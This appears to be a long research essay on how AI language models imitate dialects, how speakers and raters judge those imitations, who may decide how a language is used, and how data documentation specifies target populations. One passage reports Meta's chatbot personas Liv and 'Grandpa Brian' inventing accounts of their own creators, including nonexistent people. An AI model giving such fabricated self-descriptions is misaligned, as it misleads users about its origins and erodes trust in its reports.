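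This is a reasonable defence of using standard English by default when speaking to a group, although it rests on what users want, while reward models learn what raters chose. It is a weaker defence of using standard English almost all the time. If 40% of a group would rather have answers in their own dialect, a model that uses it 2% of the time serves them badly, however sound the majority's reasons are. The method doesn't require this result, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A reward model could favour standard English in general and the dialect when a user asks for it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2022, in which people could set a model to the preferences of a particular group.

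The defence doesn't apply when someone asks a model to write as a member of a group. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models asked for British English moved towards it but often kept a preference for American forms. Users who ask for British English are very unlikely to want that. To correct this preference, developers need raters who know the variety. A rater who has never heard Glaswegian can't tell which of two attempts is closer to it, and will probably choose the one that is easier to read.

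## What speakers say when asked to judge the imitation

Developers could replace raters who don't know a dialect with people who speak it. Several research teams have done this, and speakers notice faults that word counts and classifiers miss. But the results depend on which speakers take part and what they are asked. The same person may agree that a sentence is in the dialect, say she would never use it herself, and object to a chatbot using it.

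### Seventy-six Bavarians

In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) had GPT-4o-mini generate 1,500 questions and answers in Bavarian, a German dialect without a standard spelling. To check the quality, they put ten short exchanges in an online survey, which 76 dialect speakers completed. The model had written nine of the answers, and a native speaker had translated the tenth. Respondents rated whether each answer contained dialect and whether they would say something like it themselves.

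| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | Contains dialect | I would say this |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Hand-translated answer | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The translated answer was clearly more dialectal, but its lead was much smaller when people considered whether they would say it themselves. A sentence that sounds natural to one Bavarian may not sound natural to another. The answer people were most willing to use was *I hab's vergessen* ("I forgot"), which the model wrote and which contains only one dialect word. Training a model to sound as dialectal as possible would steer it away from sentences like this.

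Winkler and colleagues picked the nine answers to show different faults, and had themselves graded six of them as low quality. The survey therefore tests whether other speakers share their judgement, and its averages don't measure how good the model's Bavarian usually is. The raters certainly agreed with them about *Es steht's im Kühlschrank*, which got very poor ratings. It was supposed to mean that the beer is in the fridge, but in Bavarian it means "you are in the fridge", addressed to several people. However, raters accepted *I schau ma amoi* as dialect, although Winkler and colleagues think its wrong pronoun shows that it is fake. The raters may have missed the mistake, or thought that a sentence can contain dialect and still be wrong.

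Raters from Upper Bavaria gave higher ratings than those from Lower Bavaria. The translator comes from the border between the two regions, and Winkler and colleagues count Upper Bavaria as her region, which could explain a higher rating for her own sentence. Upper Bavarian raters may have rated the generated answers higher because these often resemble colloquial German, which people in and around Munich, in Upper Bavaria, may hear more often. But both groups were small and more raters came from Reddit than from any other source, so the gap could also be due to chance or to who happened to see the link. Winkler and colleagues collected no other personal details, so nobody can check whether the two groups also differed in age.

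### Should a model say "youse"?

For *DialectLLM*, a system for generating conversations in nine varieties of English, researchers asked linguists and native speakers from each country to rate how common each grammatical feature is, from 1 to 4, and then to decide whether a model should use it. The Bavarian survey did not separate these two questions. The features came from eWAVE, the linguists' database that Painter and colleagues also used. All the judges rated "like" as a filler word ("I am, like, really tired") as common, and all of them thought that models should avoid it. The strictest country's judges ruled out about 90% of the features.

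The first rating matters when a model speaks as a member of a group, and the second matters when it speaks to the group. A help line that follows only the first rating will say "youse" to customers who find that ridiculous. A model that follows only the second will drop "youse" from a story narrated by a Dubliner.

The assistant-style replies that native speakers preferred, as mentioned earlier, had only the approved features, while the user-style replies had all the features that people use. On average, raters preferred the toned-down reply in 80.65% of pairs and the fuller one in 4.23%. The averages hide large differences between countries:

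| | Toned-down reply preferred | No clear preference | Fuller reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippines | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australia | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scotland | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| India | 53% | 41% | 6% |

Part of this preference may come from the raters' instructions. In an earlier comparison with a rival system, raters read that users may say things like "ain't got none" but that "the model generally should not". The comparison in the table followed a similar procedure. If its raters read the same guidance, many of them may have applied it. The Indian result suggests that the guidance did not fully determine raters' choices, though perhaps the two Indian versions differed less from each other.

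A rater can prefer one reply to a worse one without thinking that any real speaker would write it. This could be true of a toned-down Australian example that begins "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!" and recommends restaurants with "chockers car parks".

The definition of dialect is a bigger problem for anyone imitating a particular group. *DialectLLM* defines dialects by country, although it separates Scottish English from British English. The researchers took some care to cover variety within countries, recruiting a Yoruba, an Igbo and a Hausa speaker for Nigeria. But they told judges to consider general usage in the country instead of their own, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A Yoruba speaker therefore has to guess how Hausa speakers talk. If the judges answer from their own experience anyway, a feature that only Igbo speakers use may lose by two votes to one.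 One annotator remarked that a feature was common in Dublin, which a single label for Ireland cannot record. One linguist per country did the rating for Canada, Australia, Britain and the United States.

A company that can maintain only one product version per country could defend this choice, and the researchers leave finer distinctions to later work. But their ratings can't help someone who wants a model to write like a person from Cork.

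### Reactions to chatbots that use AAE

A better imitation of a user's dialect can still annoy that user. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. The speakers rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, including AAE, 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than replies to standard American and British English.

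These comparisons involve different raters as well as different replies. Jamaicans judged the replies to Jamaican messages and Americans judged the replies to American ones, so some of the gap in ratings could reflect how readily each group notices or reports an insult. The messages also differed in register, from personal letters for Nigeria to text messages for Singapore.

Fleisig and colleagues also found an effect that doesn't have this weakness, because each rater saw both ordinary replies and replies that imitated the style of the message. GPT-3.5's imitations showed less understanding of the message and more stereotyping than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer, friendlier and better at understanding the writer, but stereotyping was 18% worse than with GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single score for quality,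 which could have risen while the stereotyping got worse.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied people's behaviour as well as their opinions. They recruited 498 Black Americans who use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant offered help in standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept its answer or work out their own.

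The table shows which assistant did better on each measure. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted its help more often | standard (0.12) | no clear difference |
| Trusted it more | standard (0.19) | no clear difference |
| Found it more satisfying | standard (0.20) | no clear difference |
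| Found it less frustrating | standard (0.21) | standard (0.25) |
| Felt more of a social presence | no clear difference | slang (0.23) |
| Preferred it overall | standard (0.44) | no clear difference |

AAE speakers preferred the standard assistant fairly clearly, but it made little difference to whether they took its advice.

The way Basoah and colleagues chose the AAE phrases may have worked against the AAE assistant. They had GPT-4 translate 196 stock phrases and kept only those that at least four out of five checkers identified as AAE. This rule selects heavily marked phrases. An AAE speaker may well use phrases that also pass for standard English, but those would probably have failed the test. Participants saw only these prepared phrases and never talked to a live model.

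The table also leaves out about a fifth of the AAE speakers, who did not think the assistant had succeeded in using AAE. Excluding them makes it less likely that the result is simply due to the assistant using AAE badly, although people can recognise a dialect and still find it badly done.

Participants who objected to the AAE assistant gave different reasons. One thought that it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and better AAE might have satisfied that person. Another disliked an AI using such language at all, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, and would presumably dislike a perfect imitation just as much. A third complained that the assistant didn't seem to know "proper English", which is a criticism of AAE itself. Others enjoyed it, including one who said that its answers "felt more like me talking". The average rating combines all of these views, so a developer can't use it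 to decide whether to improve the imitation or abandon it.

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer judges but screened them more strictly. The twelve judges were students at one university who had grown up around AAE, had used it for at least the past five years and used it often, in at least three settings. They rated written conversations in which three models used light, medium or heavy AAE, or standard English. Standard English did best on every measure, and heavy AAE did worst.

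The order changed when eight students judged spoken versions. Finch and colleagues built an African American voice from a recorded interview with an AAE speaker. The students liked this voice best when it spoke standard English, and they preferred it to a standard American voice even when it used light AAE. They still disliked heavy AAE. The gains were modest, and these students only partly overlapped with those who judged the written versions. But the result suggests that students who rejected written AAE were not rejecting an assistant that sounded like them. Written replies in heavy AAE contained, on average, more than three respellings to show pronunciation, which a voice doesn't need and which may have looked like mockery.

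Finch and colleagues had asked for the AAE of a middle-aged African American woman, but the students also commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. In the 1990s, Marcyliena Morgan had made much the same complaint about linguists' choice of speakers.

Some of the hostility may be towards the machine rather than its dialect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a named style, such as Cockney. One passage came from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels thus raised GPT-4's share by almost 14 percentage points. These were literary exercises, and participants did not have to know Cockney to judge it. Still,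 participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues knew they were dealing with a language model, and they might have judged the same phrases differently if a person had written them.

### How researchers pick their judges

Readers often can't tell who the judges in a study were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,603 papers from the main natural language processing conferences between 2018 and 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or rated text. The papers gave some information about recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but about the raters' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for only 18.7%. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset.

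Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract these facts, and its answers matched their checked answers about as closely as two human readers' answers matched each other. They picked papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so reporting in the field as a whole may be worse. Some researchers probably checked their raters' proficiency without mentioning it. Even so, a reader can usually find out where the raters came from but not whether they knew the language well.

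In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta (2025) were much more explicit about who their raters were. They collected 81,014 ratings of how native-like models' replies are in 47 language varieties. They hired native speakers from each variety's region and screened them with tests. One or two trained experts per language gave the other raters feedback, and at least three people rated each pair of replies. These rules would have excluded many of the raters in other studies, though they rely on the disputed idea of a native speaker.

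The researchers also choose which varieties to include. The list has separate entries for Mexican and European Spanish, but only one for German and none for Bavarian. It includes Modern Standard Arabic, which people mostly learn at school, so "native speaker" has an unusual meaning there.

Whitehouse and colleagues report high agreement, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. This measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers themselves struggled to agree in a pilot, when they rated how well replies in five languages they speak fitted the local culture. On a five-point scale, 75% of paired ratings were within one point of each other, compared with 52% expected from random choices. They then rewrote the prompts and gave raters more precise guidelines. In the final dataset, the share within one point rose to 84% for these languages overall, although for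 Italian it fell from 79% to 71%.

Under the new guidelines for raters, a reply with a helpful tone, for example, had to follow the user's instructions and offer emotional support. Raters who accept this definition will agree with each other more, including those who would otherwise have found emotional support from a chatbot intrusive. Whitehouse and colleagues write that native-like quality is "a socially conditioned range of stylistic choices" rather than one fixed target. But they combine the raters' scores by majority vote or averaging, which leaves one target per reply.

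### What disagreement means

Suppose half the raters accept a sentence as good Bavarian and half reject it. Some raters may have been careless or may hardly speak the dialect. The sentence may also be normal in one region and odd in another, or neighbours who grew up together may disagree about it.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations. If they show people the same sentence again a few weeks later, careless raters will often contradict themselves, while people with a settled opinion mostly won't. Researchers can also divide the raters by region to see whether neighbours agree with each other. In an invented example, 80% of Upper Bavarians accept a sentence and 20% of Lower Bavarians do. With equal numbers from each region, two raters picked at random agree half the time, as often as if they were guessing. Two raters from the same region agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and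 two from different regions in only 32%.

Whether a majority accepts this sentence depends on where the raters come from. If 60% come from Upper Bavaria and the rest from Lower Bavaria, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% accept it and it passes. If only 40% come from Upper Bavaria, 44% accept it and it fails. Both calculations are correct, so the researcher has to decide whether the target is Upper Bavarian, Lower Bavarian or some mixture. With a single rater per dialect, as in the AMIYA competition, the researcher can't see this problem.

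Some disagreement will remain even among people of the same region, age and background who each give the same answer when asked twice. That makes it hard to maintain that the group has one correct way of saying the thing. Such disagreement seems most likely over what is appropriate. The three speakers of African American English (AAE) who checked web text for Deas and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether it had AAE features, but hardly at all on whether a model should produce it. Better training might have brought their answers closer together, but probably by teaching them someone else's policy on what a model should produce.

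Some imitations are wrong, and when all or most raters reject a sentence, as most did with the people in the fridge, a developer has good reason to drop it. A split vote is a weaker reason, because the sentence may be ordinary for the people who accepted it.

### What willing raters cannot show

The judges in these studies chose to take part, much as people choose to post online. Suppose a tenth of a group answers a survey and 80% of them approve of an imitation. Approval in the whole group could then be anywhere from 8%, if everyone else disapproves, to 98%, if everyone else approves. The survey can't narrow this range without an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Someone who finds it insulting for a company to copy her dialect may well refuse to help improve the copy, and people who are seldom online will rarely see the invitation. Students and Prolific users may also be more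 used to chatbots than their grandparents.

Asking people whether they would say a sentence differs from recording what they say. A person who considers African American English improper may deny using a form that she uses every day at home.

Ratings of single replies miss faults that appear only when someone reads many replies. One participant in the study by Basoah and colleagues objected that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", though each phrase might have been fine by itself. Similarly, a Bavarian would have no reason to object to one answer about beer, but Winkler and colleagues found that beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional inns came up repeatedly in the 1,500 Bavarian exchanges that GPT-4o-mini generated. The Bavarian words for them never appeared in the 1,500 exchanges it generated in standard German.

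## Cases in which authority over a language was disputed

The speakers in these studies each judged a few sentences and answered only for themselves. Other people and institutions have supplied a language, or controlled recordings of it, on behalf of all its speakers. Some of them didn't know the language, while others knew it well but had no obvious right to decide for its other speakers.

### A third of Scots Wikipedia

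Scots is a close relative of English, spoken mainly in the Lowlands of Scotland, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Its Wikipedia edition opened in 2005. In August 2020, a Reddit user called Ultach revealed that a single editor had written around 20,000 of its articles, about a third of the total. According to Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager* (2020), he had begun at 12 and become an administrator of the site. He was from North Carolina and could not speak Scots. Most of his articles were in English, respelled to suggest a Scottish accent.

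Ultach denied that the complaint was gatekeeping against a learner who makes a few mistakes. It concerned the editor's knowledge of Scots, so it would have applied to a Scot who had never learned the language but not to a fluent American. Robert McColl Millar, a University of Aberdeen professor who studies Scots, also concluded that the editor knew very little of it. The editor apologised, and Scots speakers and other Wikipedia volunteers reviewed his work and deleted most of it. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. In November 2026 it had about 34,000 articles and three administrators.

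Scots has no single agreed standard. In National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?*, Emma Harper, a member of the Scottish Parliament, describes how the Scots of Aberdeenshire differs from that of Ayrshire and Glasgow. An activist named Pennie adds, "Everyone's got their own standard." People who disagree about the best Scots could still call a text wrong, and could agree that these articles were not written in anyone's Scots.

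The problem lasted seven years, perhaps partly because many readers already thought all written Scots was a joke and so could not tell good Scots from bad. In 2008, well before the teenager began, a Scottish newspaper's literary editor called the site a parody at worst, and a Conservative politician called it a cheap attempt to create a language. A Wikipedia editor once proposed closing it, believing it was a prank.

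By 2020 the articles had also spread beyond Wikipedia. Google's multilingual BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, was trained on the hundred or so largest Wikipedia editions, including the Scots one. One boy in North Carolina therefore made up a large part of the model's source population for Scots. Deleting his articles two years later did not change the model, which Google had already trained.

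### Greenlandic without Greenlanders

Greenlandic is Greenland's official language and has roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces the decision of Wikimedia's Language Committee, the volunteers who rule on opening and closing language editions. On 12 September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the site. It found that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Many were machine-translated, at first by experimental Greenlandic programs and later by tools such as Google Translate. Anything worth keeping was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia hosts trial editions.

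In *Greenland*, a Eurac Research article on the island's language politics, Mattia Zeba describes volunteer Kenneth Wehr's attempt to rescue the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Wehr found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but made no sense. Zeba warns of a "doom loop", in which bad translations go online, developers train new models on them, and the next translations are worse. This is a real danger for a language with so little text online, but Zeba does not measure how much the articles have damaged any model's Greenlandic. Closing the site prevents new errors there but does not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded.

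Greenlanders seem to have had little part in the closure either. Wehr is a German who studied Greenlandic, and the committee could cite only a "seemingly negative attitude" to the project in Greenland. The decision was still sensible, because someone who has learned a language can recognise nonsense in it, and without fluent volunteers nobody could have kept the nonsense out. Deciding which kind of Greenlandic the site should contain would have required many more Greenlanders.

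### Who built Liv?

In 2023 Meta released 28 AI personas, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*. One was Liv, whose profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The account had a label identifying Meta as its manager.

Karen Attiah, then a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Liv who had made it. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reports that Liv listed ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. A language model can produce a plausible list of developers without any information about who they were, though many people took Liv's answer as an admission. The answer matched what critics often write about technology companies, which is also in the text that models learn from.

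In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah warned against taking Liv's answers as fact. Its answers to her described an African American father and a white mother, while its answers to other users described an Italian American family. Meta did not reply to NPR, but its spokesperson told Morrow that the personas were an early experiment and that Meta was removing them because a bug stopped people from blocking them. Meta took Liv down on 3 January 2025 without saying who had designed it, so the public still doesn't know whether any Black women were involved in the design.

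Another persona, "Grandpa Brian", gave a more reassuring but false account of its origins. Its answers to Morrow described the kind of process a careful developer might document, with interviews of 100 retirees arranged through a New York charity and the real Brian's daughter as a consultant. The charity, the daughter and the real Brian did not exist. A chatbot's description of its source population is worthless as evidence, whether it sounds damning or responsible, unless the developer has records that support it.

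Attiah's other objections don't depend on who built Liv. When asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv cited Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens, which Attiah found stereotyped. Better data or Black designers might have prevented this, but Attiah doubted that hiring more Black creators to make "better Black bots" was the answer, and said she would prefer humans. Greater accuracy would not have satisfied her, or the AAE speakers in the study by Basoah and colleagues who disliked an AI using their dialect at all.

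### Owners, guardians and academies

Some institutions now claim the right to decide how developers use a language, and they base the claim on quite different things.

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster belonging to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked the public to read sentences in te reo Māori, the Māori language, to train a speech-recognition program. About 2,500 people signed up and supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted such recordings. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, who should share in any benefit, and does not claim to own them. Its authority comes from its ties to the tribes and from having asked the speakers.

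Te Hiku's authority covers only its own recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition program trained on audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours in Māori. Te Hiku's staff called this another case of colonisation. Their refusal to share the recordings had protected the voices of the people who trusted them, but it could not stop other companies from training models on Māori speech from elsewhere.

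Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, reached an agreement with Google before the recordings from their project, Elevate Black Voices, were made public. In June 2025 they announced that the project had collected 600 hours of African American English (AAE) from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and controls the licences, and it planned to give other historically Black colleges and universities access first. Google can use the recordings to improve its products. The main aim is for speech recognition to understand AAE speakers, so nobody needs to decide how a machine should sound when it speaks AAE.

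Ownership lets Howard turn away a company that wants to build another Liv. Whether the 600 hours are representative depends on whom the researchers recruited, not on who owns them. AAE speakers also did not choose Howard to act for them. The best argument for the arrangement is that a Black university has closer ties to these speakers than Google does, and more to lose if they feel cheated.

Africa has too many languages for a single owner. Chenai Chair leads the African Languages Hub at Masakhane, which began as a network of volunteers building technology for African languages. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), she points out that the continent has over 2,000 languages and argues that no single body can do the work. She wants linguists, sociologists, speakers, governments and African companies involved. A project may also need the approval of a chief or village headman.

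Chair has seen younger people want to record a language to feel closer to their families while older relatives absolutely refused. If a community declines, she thinks the project should document the refusal and not go ahead. But she says her colleagues often ask who owns a language and who can give permission, and she admits she doesn't have the answer. She also notes that patriarchal customs can keep women from taking part, so a headman's approval doesn't settle the question either.

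The Royal Spanish Academy bases its claim to authority over Spanish on its role in setting rules for the language. It has published dictionaries since the eighteenth century and now agrees its norms with 22 other academies across the Spanish-speaking world. In 2019 it launched LEIA, a project on the Spanish language and artificial intelligence. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Amazon agreed to draw on its dictionary, grammar and spelling rules. The Academy feared that machines would otherwise develop their own varieties of Spanish and weaken the unity of the language.

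The Academy's norm is broader than the speech of Madrid. It accepts *vos tenés* ("you have") as educated usage in Argentina, where a Spaniard would say *tú tienes*. But it prefers *haya* to *haiga*, a form of the verb *haber* that it rejects, though many rural people use it in both Spain and Latin America. An assistant addressing the public has good reason to write *haya*, but a model imitating a farmer who says *haiga* would be inaccurate if it did the same. Rules about acceptable forms also don't show how often people use them. The Academy's large corpora could provide some of this information, though they consist mostly of written text.

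### Varieties with no spelling and no state

Most languages have nothing like the Academy. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), whose title is South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?", examines the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, and the varieties of Kurdish. Two of the three researchers know these cases as speakers.

About 300,000 people use South Tyrolean dialects as their main everyday speech and also write them on WhatsApp and social media, without an agreed spelling. Schools and offices use standard German, so no institution has needed to set a norm for the dialects. The dialects also have no ISO 639 code, the short label used to identify a language in catalogues, so South Tyrolean text counts as Bavarian, which has about 15 million speakers. A Bavarian collection that represented all speakers proportionally would be about 2% South Tyrolean.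 Several chatbots answered yes to the title question of Platzgummer's paper, but the large benchmarks include no South Tyrolean, so they can't be used to check that answer.

Hardly anyone has asked South Tyroleans what they want from this technology. The nearest evidence is a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects in seven countries, who cared more about software that understands dialect than about software that produces it. One project began with a request from within South Tyrol for automatic transcripts and subtitles. Its developers retrained Whisper on local speech and reduced the share of words it got wrong from 56% to 12%. The transcripts are in standard German, so the developers didn't have to choose a spelling for the dialect. Platzgummer would like a system that writes dialect for her own research, and its developers would have to make that choice.

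Over 40 million people speak Kurdish, but several states divide them, and some of those states have suppressed the language. Turkey banned its public use until 1991. Kurds write it in different alphabets, mostly Latin for Northern Kurdish and Arabic for Central Kurdish. Platzgummer and colleagues compare the support that each variety receives:

| Variety | Where institutions support it | Google or Microsoft translation |
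|---|---|---|
| Central Kurdish (Sorani) | education, media, press, official use | yes |
| Northern Kurdish (Kurmanji) | education, media, press, official use | yes |
| Southern Kurdish | press, publishing | no |
| Zazaki | media, publishing | no |
| Hawrami | publishing | no |
| Laki | none | no |

Platzgummer and colleagues fear that if developers adapt Central Kurdish material to include Southern Kurdish speakers, those speakers would split, with some switching to Central Kurdish online and others to Persian or Arabic. This is plausible because most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 already know the state language well, but no one has observed such a split.

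Even the boundary of Kurdish is disputed. Speakers of Zazaki and Hawrami identify as ethnic Kurds, while some linguists classify both as separate, closely related languages. A developer who defines Kurdish by identity would include these speakers, and one who follows those linguists would leave them out. Sociolinguists have the same difficulty defining a speech community, but here exclusion can also leave people without a translation service.

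### What gives anyone the right to decide?

These disputes often conflate whether an imitation is accurate with whether anyone may make it. The Scots Wikipedia editor was allowed to contribute because anyone may edit the site, but he didn't know the language. A linguist with a hundred hours of secret recordings might produce a very accurate imitation that she had no right to make.

#### Consent

Speakers have a strong claim to be asked because they bear the consequences. Chair points out that once states and companies can process a language, they can also use that ability for surveillance. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), developers in the Inuit regions of Canada argue that their language technology should stay community-owned as a defence against malicious uses of AI.

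A model trained on the speech of people who agreed to be recorded also learns how other speakers of the language talk, because their grammar and vocabulary are largely the same. In New Zealand's 2018 census, about 186,000 people could hold a conversation in Māori, so the 2,500 who signed up for Te Hiku's recordings were a little over 1% of them. They could give permission only for their own voices, not on behalf of the other 99%. If every speaker had a veto, nobody could build a model, and under majority rule developers would copy the speech of people who had voted against it.

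Communities therefore rely on representatives, who may not represent everyone. Platzgummer and colleagues want community organisations to check models for violations of local norms, but warn that such reviews can turn into policing, with one faction deciding what counts as authentic. They recommend that reviewers stay alert to this, which is good advice but doesn't give reviewers a procedure to follow. The quarrel Chair describes between elders and young people needs a rule. One reasonable rule would let adults record their own everyday speech, and give families and elders more say over ceremonies, inherited stories and recordings of the dead. It would not satisfy elders who want the language itself kept private to protect the community, which is a serious concern.

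Honouring a refusal also changes the sample. If the elders decline to be recorded, the recordings represent younger speakers, and a developer should say that the model imitates younger people's language, not the whole community's.

#### Expert description

Expertise matters most for accuracy. Millar could explain what was wrong with the Scots articles. A linguist who has compared dialects can tell a regional form from a mistake, which a speaker from one town might not be able to do. Experts can also describe varieties that no government recognises.

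Other speakers have some reason to be cautious about linguists, who favoured elderly villagers in one period and teenage boys in another, and sometimes excluded speakers who didn't fit their idea of the dialect. Platzgummer and colleagues add that language documentation often treats writing as the proper form of a language, so linguists devise a spelling before anyone builds technology. If people mainly speak the dialect, the linguists' choices can then become part of what an AI imitates. Experts can reduce this problem by reporting variation instead of picking a correct form, though knowing how people talk doesn't entitle anyone to copy them.

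#### Official norms

An official norm is public, so developers can look it up, schools can teach it, and people who dislike it know whom to complain to. Greenland's Language Secretariat, established in 1998, sets spelling and approves new words. In *Why is Oqaaserpassualeriffik necessary?*, its case for Greenlandic technology, the secretariat writes that linguists generally regard advanced language technology as the most effective safeguard against early language death. This overstates the agreement, since many linguists would say it matters more that parents speak the language to their children. But an official body with trained staff could at least have stopped the kind of text that filled Greenlandic Wikipedia.

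An official norm can also disadvantage some speakers, as in Greenland, where the standard is based on the speech of the west coast. People in the east speak Tunumiisut and those in the far north speak Inuktun, and neither group can easily understand the standard without learning it. Zeba writes that both groups must use it in school and in dealings with the government, and that some East Greenlanders resent this as a form of colonialism within Greenland. An assistant that follows the norm would write correct Greenlandic but would not sound like anyone in the east, so it would be wrong to describe its output as "how Greenlanders talk".

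This objection applies most strongly to using a norm for imitation. East Greenlanders who already read the standard may be content to get a tax letter in it, as many South Tyroleans probably are with standard German. A norm also can't help the many communities that have none. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices and software don't support, and probably few of them have an academy.

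#### Open use

A developer can answer all these claims by saying that nobody owns a language. People learn each other's languages without permission, and Scots and Māori need learners to survive. Restrictions can also hurt the speakers they are meant to protect. Platzgummer and colleagues support communities' control over their data but complain that researchers, diaspora groups and companies keep Kurdish collections to themselves. Other researchers then can't build on the work, which discourages investment and leads to less data. A small Kurdish start-up would suffer from this more than Google, which can afford to collect its own data.

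Openness, though, favours whoever has the most computing power, and the speakers seldom do. Chair asks whether the people who supply the data are also building the products. An open licence gives speakers no way to insist on a share, or to object when a company uses their voices for a persona. Howard's plan to serve Black colleges first is one compromise, since it gives other researchers access, but not on equal terms.

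The claim that a language is free for all is more convincing for grammar and vocabulary than for recordings. Learning Māori takes nothing from the teacher, but a company that copies her voice may harm her directly. Even if a court or council gave speakers full control of their recordings, developers could still train on whatever else was online, which for Greenlandic includes machine translations. Fluent speakers who withhold good recordings may therefore protect themselves but end up with a worse imitation of their language. This gives them a reason, though not an obligation, to license some recordings on their own terms.

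## How to specify and audit an imitation target

Whoever has the right to decide how an AI system speaks still has to write the decision down precisely enough for an outsider to check it. Developers already have standard forms for describing their data, and a European Union law requires representative data. But these mostly concern the source population and give little help in defining the reference population that a system should resemble.

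### Forms, questionnaires and a law

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that every collection of language data come with a written description of its origins. At the time, many researchers did not even name the language they had studied. Surveys of papers at two conferences put the share at between 33% and 81%, and the unnamed language always seemed to be English. A data statement covers:

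- why the collectors chose these texts
- the language variety, both as a standard code and in words, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California
- the speakers' number, age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class
- similar details about the annotators, who label or transcribe the data
- the time, place, setting and intended audience
- the genre and topic

All of this describes texts already collected. Bender and Friedman ask users of a dataset to compare it with their goals and report any mismatch, but the form has no entry for the goal. Even with an accurate statement about MADAR's sentences from Fes, a developer could treat them as the speech of all Morocco.

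Real statements can also give little detail about the speakers. The one for *NatCS* (2023), a set of American customer-service conversations, gives the variety as US English with no particular sub-type and describes the speakers only as men and women of various ages. The statement for *DaN+* (2021), a Danish collection, lists the gender, age, ethnicity and class of its social media writers as unknown, but gives these details for the four people who labelled the text. *CS-Dialogue* (2025) records which region each of its 200 Mandarin-English speakers came from, but does not systematically record the dialect or language they spoke at home, and it warns readers not to treat region as a dialect label. Bender and Friedman argue that an explicit "unknown" is still informative. That seems right, since it at least keeps readers from assuming that somebody checked the missing details.

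Datasheets serve a similar purpose through a list of questions. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) includes questions about how a dataset's makers decided which groups of speakers to focus on, whether they used standard definitions of those groups, and how the groups are distributed in the data. These questions come closer to the choice of a reference population, but a team could give any truthful answer, even that it focused on whoever replied to its advertisement.

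The EU's AI Act goes further by setting a standard that data must meet. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the Act's rule on data, requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data represent, look for gaps, and account for the place and setting where people will use the system.

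Article 10 does not define "sufficiently" or set a test or threshold for it. Technical standards could do so, but the European Commission reported that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline. The article also does not specify which differences between people matter. It refers to the people on whom the system will be used. For a hiring program, these are the applicants, but for a chatbot that imitates Dubliners to amuse tourists, they would arguably be the tourists.

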